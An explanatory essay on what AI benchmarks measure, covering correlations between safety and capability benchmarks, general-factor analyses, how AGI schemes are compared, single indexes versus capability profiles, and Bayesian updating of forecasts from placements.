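Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety, including bias and refusing harmful requests. Benchmark designers describe their aims inconsistently, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks into eleven concepts themselves. They dropped four benchmarks on which the top models barely beat the middling one, and four on which formatting problems had distorted the rankings. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

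Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent test. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model that scored well on one bias benchmark could easily score badly on another. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated things, so the benchmarks aren't necessarily poor. But anyone who reads that a model "scored well on bias" needs to know which benchmark was used.

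Capability benchmarks, by contrast, correlated well with each other, but a reasoning benchmark correlated with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark. Apart from summarization, which did stand out, the average correlation between benchmarks of the same capability equaled the average between benchmarks of different capabilities to two decimal places.

Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each one right or wrong. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

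chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%, and if its ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the formula twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They measured how well each version predicted answers they had held back, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The more the separate abilities improve the predictions, the less alike the two benchmarks are.

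| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.0323 | 0.0319 to 0.0326 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.018 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 | 0.0019 to 0.0024 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

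By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks differ from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differs from a knowledge benchmark. The last row shows that the method can detect a real distinction. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. The rank correlation between scores for refusing harmful requests and scores for avoiding over-refusal was −0.42.

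The intervals in this table are narrow because they reflect only the choice of test questions. A different set of models or benchmarks could shift the figures much more.

Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138) when the researchers sorted formats into multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, and answers graded by an AI model. When they separated only AI-graded benchmarks from all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. The result was even more extreme for bias benchmarks. A benchmark's gender-bias score correlated more strongly with its own race-bias score than with gender-bias scores from other benchmarks, by an average of 0.72.

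The study also tested whether particular benchmarks were mislabeled. BBQ, which companies often report as their only test of bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong, given only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

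The main results hold separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and the format effect is larger among the later ones. But the study left out tasks that take several turns, such as an ARC-AGI-3 game or a week of office work. It also limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens, so most of the models couldn't work through a problem before answering. Scores on reasoning tests may therefore have resembled scores on knowledge tests more than they would have with a higher limit.

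### One general factor

Capability benchmarks may also fail to separate because some models are better than others at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues didn't control for this. In people, scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively, and psychologists summarize this with a general factor, a single number per person that captures as much as possible of what the tests share.

The strength of such a factor depends on how closely the tests agree. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, one number per test-taker can capture this share of the total variation:

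share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The first principal component explains 25% of the variance in scores on four unrelated tests, and 92.5% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.9. For people's scores on cognitive tests, it typically explains between 40% and 60%.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one component captured 79.4% of the variation in scores. GDPval and three other benchmarks of professional or tool-using work did not form a separate factor, although several factors together predicted held-out scores slightly better than a single index. One organization ran all the tests in the same harness, so the shared method may have contributed to the agreement.

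The number of smaller factors beneath the general one is much less certain. Zhu describes one earlier study that found three and another that found eight, and attributes the difference partly to the statistical rules for deciding which factors to keep.

Researchers also disagree about what the general factor represents. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it mostly stands in for model size. In scores for 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared, and size explained just under half of how models differed on that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

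Kearns then modeled the scores with size included and with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line connecting ability to score. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory. But the S-shaped curve produced almost the same split without size in the model (41%, 37% and 14%), so adding size did not cause the split. The average correlation after removing size is also still substantial, at 0.48. Size probably explains part of the general factor, and it's hard to say how much of the rest is general ability.

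Developers of leading models often don't publish their size, so Zhu removed the effect of release date instead. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so it could be zero. Such corrections are also hard to interpret because newer and larger models really are more capable, so removing the effect of date or size removes some real ability along with any spurious variation.

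There is also some evidence that the factor is weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% from April to September 2024, and 64% after that. Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories used to share an approach of bigger models and more data, then began to specialize in areas such as long chains of reasoning and tool use.

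The fall to 64% is weak evidence. Many scores were missing, so the three figures come from eight, seven and four models. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were random numbers. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

The earlier fall is more believable. On five benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain this, because models within a period came out close together. But the first period lasted about a year and the second only six months, so progress over time could have raised the earlier figure more. The older benchmarks were also getting too easy. When all the good models score above 90%, the differences between them are mostly noise and the correlations fall, even if the models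 haven't specialized.

Krakauer reports another sign of specialization, but it can be explained by the method used to find it. After subtracting the general factor from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between them were negative, as they might be if getting better at one task made models worse at another. But the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the general factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not there are any trade-offs, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

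The factor looks strong again when all the periods are pooled. One component captures 90% of the variation in the five benchmarks, or 77% after removing the trend over time, and no second factor passes a test against randomly shuffled data. So these scores clearly contain a general factor, but confirming that it is fading would require more models and harder benchmarks.

Two AGI schemes can easily agree without measuring the same thing. Among children between 5 and 15, shoe size goes up with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, two schemes that score models from 2023 to 2026 will probably rank them alike, even if one tests law and the other tests spatial puzzles, because newer models tend to do better at both. We could conclude little from a correlation of 0.8 between the schemes until we knew how they correlate with a test of something else entirely, or how well they agree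 on models of the same age and size.

### Writing down the theory first

Freiesleben thinks AI researchers often work in the wrong order. They build a benchmark, call it a reasoning test, and only later ask what it measures. Freiesleben wants them to start with a nomological network, specifying which tasks make up reasoning and which other abilities should rise with it. They would then build tests for the individual tasks, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether it correlates with other abilities as predicted. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but very little with emotional intelligence.

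Unless test designers write down their predictions beforehand, they can present almost any result as a success. If a new reasoning test correlates at 0.7 with a knowledge test, its designer can say that good reasoners know a lot, and if the correlation is 0.1, that the test measures pure reasoning. A designer who had predicted a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 would have to admit in either case that something was wrong.

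When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate benchmarks carefully. That seems reasonable for now, but if a theory's supporters always blame the test, no failed prediction can count against the theory.

The obvious starting point is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the map of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their ten-domain score. Kearns objects to applying it to language models, because they may have memorized test questions and their scores depend on model size in a way that has no human equivalent. Freiesleben accepts that the map may need to change for AI but wants to start with the human version, because people who hear that a model "can reason" will assume it has the other abilities that go with reasoning in a person.

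A theory of human intelligence helps define what the word means, but it is a poor guide to which abilities will go together in a machine. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage would be a very strange combination in a person. One odd profile can't refute a claim about correlations, though, because a correlation describes a whole group of models. If every model in the group scored zero for memory storage, nobody could calculate the correlation between memory storage and any other ability.

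### The same order with different verdicts

Even a perfect correlation between two schemes' scores wouldn't show that they classify the same models as AGI. Suppose one scheme scores five models at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, another scores each of them 20 points lower, and both define AGI as a score of 75 or more. The correlation is +1, but two of the models count as AGI under the first scheme and none do under the second.

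The two schemes agree on three of five verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero, because a scheme that always answers "not AGI" would match the other 60% of the time. So two schemes can have the highest possible correlation and still show no agreement beyond chance about which models are AGI.

Correlation ignores where the scores start, how far apart they are, and where the cut scores fall. If the second scheme lowered its cut score to 55, all five verdicts would match. Finding such an adjustment requires running both schemes on the same systems, including several close to the boundary, and working out which score on one corresponds to the cut score on the other. A study of only weak models could find a high correlation but would provide no evidence about the boundary. The schemes would agree completely because every verdict would be "not AGI".

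Existing definitions of AGI probably differ in this way. An evaluator using Shane Legg's definition and one using OpenAI's more demanding definition could rank every model in the same order and still announce AGI years apart.

### What it would take to compare AGI schemes

Most AGI schemes have published placements for only a few systems, if any. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5. ARC Prize is the exception, with scores for many models.

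Correlation can't show whether two schemes measure the same thing when only two systems are compared. Unless there is a tie, the schemes either rank the systems in the same order, for a rank correlation of +1, or in opposite orders, for −1. Two unrelated schemes would therefore have an even chance of agreeing perfectly. With three systems that chance is one in six, and with five it is one in 120. Agreement on GPT-4 and GPT-5 is even weaker evidence, because GPT-5 came out more than two years later and almost any test that tracks progress would rank it higher.

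A proper comparison would need many more models. If ten models gave a correlation of 0.7 between two schemes, the 95% interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the schemes could be nearly independent or nearly equivalent. With fifty models, it would run from about 0.52 to 0.82. The models should come from many developers, since versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail together. They should also have similar release dates, so that the schemes don't agree merely because newer models score higher on both.

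There may not be fifty leading models from the same few months. Adding small, cheap models would fill the gap, but it would also strengthen the general factor, and the schemes would seem to agree because both rank strong models above weak ones. The researchers could report the correlation for all the models and for the strongest twenty alone. The second correlation would be less precise but closer to what most people want to know.

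Each scheme would also need to be applied using at least two methods. Testers could run every model in both a standard harness and its developer's preferred one, and use both human and AI graders for written answers. With only one method per scheme, a shared harness could make two schemes look alike, or different harnesses could make them look unrelated. Two teams should apply each scheme without seeing each other's scores, to show how much they disagree even when using the same scheme.

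Before testing, the researchers should publish the cut scores and their predictions. For instance, if the reasoning scores from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Burnell and colleagues measure the same thing, they should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with Burnell and colleagues' score for social cognition. If they don't, "reasoning" means different things in the two schemes, or at least one of the tests is bad.

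The computing cost would be manageable. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end H200 chips for their whole study, although long agent tasks would take far more. Testing people might be harder to organize, because Burnell and colleagues require a large sample of them to take the same tests as the AI systems. The Charter could not be included until somebody wrote a test for it.

### How to read a disagreement

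Two schemes may disagree about a system because they measure different constructs, because they set their cut scores in different places, or because at least one score is wrong. That error can come from method effects as well as random variation.

Random error is usually the easiest explanation to check when two scores differ. Suppose two tests use the same scale and each has a standard error of 6 points. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so scores of 70 and 80 could easily come from the same true ability, while 50 and 80 probably couldn't. If the gap is too large to be random, the next step is to compare scores obtained with the same method. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, is a method effect because it comes from the harness.

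Comparing several systems' underlying scores, rather than their labels, can show whether two schemes disagree only about the cut score. If both schemes rank the systems in the same order and differ only in their threshold for AGI, the parties disagree about the standard. They already agree on how the systems compare, so more testing won't resolve the disagreement, and they have to decide which standard suits their purpose.

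If two schemes rank similar models differently, and keep doing so after repeated tests with matched methods, they are probably measuring different things. Showing this takes many systems. With only one, the best evidence is usually each scheme's own description of what it counts, and sometimes even that is missing. Random error can't explain why Greg Brockman and ARC Prize disagreed about Astra, because ARC Prize doesn't treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI. But Brockman named no test, so he may have been judging something different, or judging the same thing by a lower standard.

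Some cases need a new experiment. Inkling 2 Small did very well on ARC Prize's first set of static puzzles and very badly on its interactive games, though ARC Prize designed both to test how well a system handles something new. Exploring a game may take abilities that a static puzzle doesn't, or practice on similar puzzles may have inflated the model's high score. To find out which, a tester could give the model fresh puzzles of the same difficulty in a format it has never seen. If its score fell sharply, practice would be the better explanation. If its score stayed high, the two tests probably measure different abilities.

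## Choosing between a single level and a full capability profile

A single level combines the results of tests that measure different abilities, which makes systems easier to remember and compare. A capability profile reports those results separately, so readers can look up the ability they care about. Combining scores loses information, but the loss may be harmless if systems that are good at one thing are usually good at the rest.

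### The case for one number

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general capability. The index grew out of work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones, so the records are full of gaps. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, while a complete table would have had 6,802. They filled the gaps with a formula:

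expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This method resembles the formula that Desai and colleagues used for single questions, but it covers a whole benchmark and adds a slope. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A computer searches for the values that best fit the known scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as results from other models link their tests.

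A benchmark's slope determines how fast a model's score changes as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has the gentler slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper one.

Epoch AI's capability scale has arbitrary units, which it fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. No score on the scale is defined as AGI, so a score of 155 becomes an AGI placement only if someone adds a cutoff.

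A formula with one number per model reproduces the benchmark scores surprisingly well. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. But Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to these same scores, so this doesn't show that it can predict new ones.

A better test is whether the number predicts something outside the index. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's time-horizon data to estimate how the combined capability score relates to the length of task a model can complete, then checked the relationship on the rest. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Newer models do better on almost everything, which probably accounts for part of both figures, but that doesn't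 explain why the combined score did better than most single benchmarks.

The index is also useful for studying trends, because it keeps working after individual benchmarks become too easy. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 afterwards (on the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 scores about 2.6). This was just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it produced a false detection 38% of the time, so a forecaster would want other evidence too.

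Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a possible second dimension in the scores, though it was only borderline distinguishable from noise. This dimension roughly separates models good at working as agents from models good at vision and perhaps math.

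The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can get a low score despite being very good in its field.

You can't learn much from an index about abilities that its benchmarks leave out. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate a separate cybersecurity score. Someone worried about hacking should look at that score, even though the general one sounds more comprehensive.

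### What an average hides

Suppose two AI systems answer 40 questions in each of ten domains. System A gets 60% in every domain. System B gets 95% in six domains and 7.5% in the other four. Both average 60%, but only A is suited to a job that needs at least 40% in every domain.

There are several ways to combine the ten scores:

- The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. A point gained in one domain makes up for a point lost in any other.
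- The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Low scores pull it down more than high scores pull it up.
- The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of 1/score for each domain. It punishes low scores even more.
- The lowest-score rule ignores everything except the worst domain.

| Rule | System A | System B | Combined score that guarantees at least 40 in every domain |
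|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 | 94 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 34 | about 91 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 17 | about 87 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 7.5 | 40 |

The last column shows how little a combined score can guarantee. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and 39 in the tenth would average 93.9 and still be unable to do the job. The geometric and harmonic means rank A above B, but a buyer who wanted a guarantee that any passing system could do the job would have to set the cutoff so high that A would fail too, even though A can do the job.

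The lowest-score rule works here because the job needs the same minimum in every domain. If another job needed only the six abilities at which B scores 95%, B would be the better choice and the lowest-score rule would give the wrong answer. Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses depends on the work, so no averaging rule is right for every job.

### A stricter average for GPT-4 and GPT-5

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to how Hendrycks and colleagues average their ten domains. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another. Someone who can't remember anything new will struggle with many tasks that also require reasoning, however well they reason. A general intelligence should therefore be at least adequate at everything, and its score should fall sharply if it isn't.

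Fourati treats the averaging rules as one family. Each member raises every score to a power p, takes the ordinary average, and raises the result to the power 1/p. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls toward negative infinity. Fourati's "coherence" score is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

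On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%.) Both models are old now, so the figures matter mainly for what they show about the method.

GPT-5's low coherence score comes largely from its zero for long-term memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% of full marks instead would have raised the geometric mean to about 39% and the coherence score from 24% to about 36%. A short test couldn't reliably tell an ability of 1% from zero, so it's worrying that the result depends so much on the difference.

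Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. So "58%, with zero for memory storage" is more informative than "24%", and only a few words longer.

As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where two versions got about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the same percentage on two tests needn't represent the same ability, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the match. Fourati agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the ordinary average alongside the stricter ones.

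### How much extra scores improve predictions

System B is an extreme case, and an average may be good enough if real systems rarely look like it. Zhu tested this on the July 2026 leaderboard, which had 421 model configurations with enough scores to include. The main tests used only the 96 with a complete set of scores.

The strong general factor in these scores seems to support using a single number, even for the four "economic" benchmarks, which test professional or tool-using work. But Zhu also hid each of the twelve benchmarks in turn and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. One set of predictions used only each model's average. The other used three factor scores per model, each a different weighted combination of the eleven benchmarks.

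For the economic benchmarks, the average alone accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 81%. Using three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. That is a drop in typical error from about 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks slightly better on average, so the gain wasn't specific to economic tasks.

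Those results come from ridge regression, which fits straight-line relationships and discourages large weights. They reversed when Zhu used random forests and gradient boosting, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits. The single average then had the lower squared error, by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. The ridge result is more believable, because both tree-based methods predicted the economic scores worse than ridge regression whether they used one number or three, and 96 models is a small sample for them. But Zhu didn't specify a method in the advance plan, and the reversal shows that extra scores can make predictions worse when there is too little data.

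Zhu's test also made prediction fairly easy for both approaches. When GDPval was the hidden benchmark, for example, the eleven benchmarks used to predict it included the other three economic ones. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would be closer to the position of an employer who has only academic test scores.

A buyer who wants a rough ranking loses little by using the average benchmark score. Zhu recommends publishing the separate scores alongside the average, and comparing models released at about the same time because the main factor closely follows release date.

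### Predicting success on a particular task

An employer often wants to know whether a system will succeed at one particular task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by describing the tasks as well as the systems. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other people's minds. Some scales cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.

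A system's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. In the researchers' illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, at 2 against a demand of 4, and its strength on the third scale won't help.

For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a program to predict whether the model would get a question right, using the question's demand ratings and a rating of how easy the answer was to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question. The table shows the average AUC, which can be read as the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would give an AUC of 0.5.

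| What the predictions used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Demand ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. They were still less reliable on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, especially for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The models are now old and the questions involved only text, so it's unclear how well the ratings would work for an agent that spends a day on a project.

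Average accuracy has an AUC of 0.5 on this test by construction, because someone who knows only that a model gets 80% of questions right has to give every question the same 80% chance. This doesn't show that profiles are much better than levels, since a single ability score combined with a difficulty rating for each question would also beat 0.5. When Desai and colleagues gave models separate abilities for two benchmarks instead of one shared ability, the AUC typically rose by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Much of the advantage in Zhou and colleagues' results may therefore come from knowing what the question demands. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set, so a useful profile could be quite short.

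### Matching profiles to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to connect capability profiles with actual jobs. They started with 18 capabilities, including planning, working memory and language, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 test questions on how much of each capability they required. They dropped two capabilities because the two models' ratings of them hardly agreed. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because many tended to appear in the same questions, which made them hard to measure separately.

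They then estimated profiles for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. Separately, 410 employees chose the five activities that mattered most in their jobs from a list of 18, such as problem solving, checking and building rapport. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities they thought it needed most. A system's suitability for an activity was the geometric mean of its capabilities, weighted by those points.

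Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. The order of the other systems changed little, because employees said that nearly all work relied on much the same capabilities: planning, language, memory and knowledge. A company that only wanted to pick the best of these six systems could have used a single level and got the same answer. Changing the averaging rule made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only for administration, and only under a rule that weighted strengths much more heavily than weaknesses.

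The profiles were more informative about which kinds of work might cause trouble. All six systems were strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. A company could use this to decide where to run a trial first. But the tests contained few long or interactive tasks, and the researchers tested the models without the software that a company would normally add. For example, a program that keeps track of objects for the model could make up for one of its weaknesses.

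The suitability scores also can't show whether a system is good enough for a job. Employees rated how important each capability was, but not how much of it the work required. Driving and threading a needle both depend heavily on eyesight, but that doesn't show how good a person's eyesight must be for either task. Prunty and colleagues say their scores are for comparing systems and don't give the probability that one will succeed. To apply a rule like "at least 40 in every domain", someone would have to measure the job's demands on the same scale as the system's abilities.

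### Objections to profiles

Profiles are noisier than totals because each score uses fewer questions. System A answered 400 questions, 40 in each of ten domains. If its true ability is 60%, the standard error is about 2.4 points for its total and about 7.7 points for each domain score. Even if A is equally good at everything, its lowest domain score will be about 48% on average, and at least one will probably be below 50%. A reader could easily mistake the low score for a real weakness.

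Measuring each domain as precisely as the total score would take 400 questions per domain, or 4,000 in all. For the same reason, Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks before it publishes a domain score. But noise can't explain a very large gap. System B got 3 of 40 questions right in its weak domains, and a system that could answer 40% of such questions would almost never score that low.

Profiles also make it easier to pick a favorable score. The highest of A's ten results will be about 72% on average, so its developer could advertise "72% in reasoning" or in whichever domain happened to score highest. Readers can guard against this by deciding which domains matter before they see the results. A single number has a similar problem, because a developer can choose the averaging rule. The same GPT-5 domain scores could average 58%, 24% or 16%, depending on the rule.

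The most practical objection to profiles is that they are hard to communicate. Few people will remember ten numbers, and many will average them, giving each the same weight regardless of how much it matters to them. The ten-faculty profile proposed by Burnell and colleagues also has this problem.

A smaller set of scores for particular uses may be a good compromise. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for math and software engineering. A model with a math score of 160 and a general score of 155 is as good at math as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse elsewhere. These scores are good for finding a model's relative strengths, but they can't show whether AI is improving faster at math than at coding, because Epoch AI scales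 them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

A publisher with room for only two figures could give the average and the lowest domain score, with the number of questions each is based on. For A and B, the scores would be "60, lowest 60" and "60, lowest 7.5", which is enough to tell them apart.

### When a level is enough

A single level is enough if every capability profile that could plausibly receive it would lead to the same decision. A reader can check this by listing the abilities the decision depends on, the minimum needed in each, and whether strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

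A buyer can sometimes tell from the average score alone whether they need the full profile. If a system averages 97 across ten domains, each scored out of 100, it must score at least 70 in every domain, so a buyer who needs at least 40 in each doesn't have to see the profile. A system that averages 60 could score zero in as many as four domains, so the same buyer would have to see it.

A level is also usually enough for tracking the overall pace of progress or making a first shortlist of models released around the same time. These uses depend on how systems compare in general, so an occasional system with an unusual capability profile won't change the answer much. If the shortlist is for a varied mix of office work, results from Zhu and from Prunty and colleagues suggest that the order will be roughly right.

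The full profile is necessary when one weak ability could make a decision wrong, or when one strong ability could make a system dangerous. For example, a hospital that wants an AI system to manage discharge paperwork for a month should look at its memory score, because excellent writing won't help if the system forgets which patients have gone home. If that score is close to the minimum, or is based on only 40 questions, the hospital should test memory further before relying on the system. If the profile has no memory score, the hospital needs a new test, because the system could score zero on memory whatever its other scores are.

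## Working out how far one placement should move a forecast

A placement should raise the forecast probability of a claim if the placement is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change and is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% chance means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

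odds after = odds before × (chance of the placement if the claim is true / chance of the placement if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to handle discharge paperwork for a month without a clerk. (All the numbers here are invented.) It first writes down a test, such as a month's trial in which no patient goes home with the wrong papers. It puts the chance that the model will pass at 30%, because three of the last ten tools it bought did what the supplier promised. Then a scheme places the model at "Expert". The hospital thinks a model that could do the job would have an 80% chance of reaching that level, and a model that couldn't would have a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which doubles the odds from about 0.43 to 0.86 and raises the forecast to about 46%.

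If the model had missed the level, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.6, or a third, and the forecast would have dropped to 12.5%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the original 30%. The hospital gave "Expert" a probability of 52%, and 52% of 46.2 plus 48% of 12.5 is 30. A forecaster who would raise the forecast after a pass but leave it unchanged after a fail has made a mistake.

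Even if every model able to do the paperwork would reach Expert, the placement is weak evidence when most models that can't do it reach Expert too. If 90% of them do, the ratio of the two rates is only about 1.1, and the forecast should go from 30% to about 32%. People often miss this because they think only about the models that can do the paperwork.

A forecaster can also work backward from a change that feels right to the likelihood ratio it implies. The games studio that went from 30% to 85% after a high ARC-AGI-3 score was using a ratio of about 13, while the hospital that went from 30% to 35% was using about 1.3. The studio can then ask whether such a score is thirteen times as likely from a model that can finish its unreleased game as from one that can't.

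### Where the two probabilities come from

The best source is a record of earlier placements for which somebody later checked the claim. Suppose hospitals have already tried 15 models. Five did the job and ten failed, and the scheme had placed four from each group at Expert. The rates are then 0.8 and 0.4, as in the example. But with so few cases, a rough 95% interval for their ratio runs from 0.8 to 4.8, so the forecast could reasonably be anywhere from 26% to 67%.

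Real schemes offer much less data than this. Hendrycks and colleagues have published placements for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and neither was rated AGI. Suppose the hospital's claim was false for both. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional fix for tiny samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. The chance of an "AGI" verdict then becomes 1 in 4 when the claim is false and 1 in 2 when it is true, although the second figure rests on no real cases. The ratio is again 2, but this time it comes mostly from the rule.

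Forecasters who lack a record of placements can look for a measurement closer to the outcome. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used to base this forecast on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The researchers estimate how long that gain takes to double and extend the trend. They still have to guess how large a gain an Automated Coder would bring, but speeding up engineers is at least the same kind of thing as replacing them.

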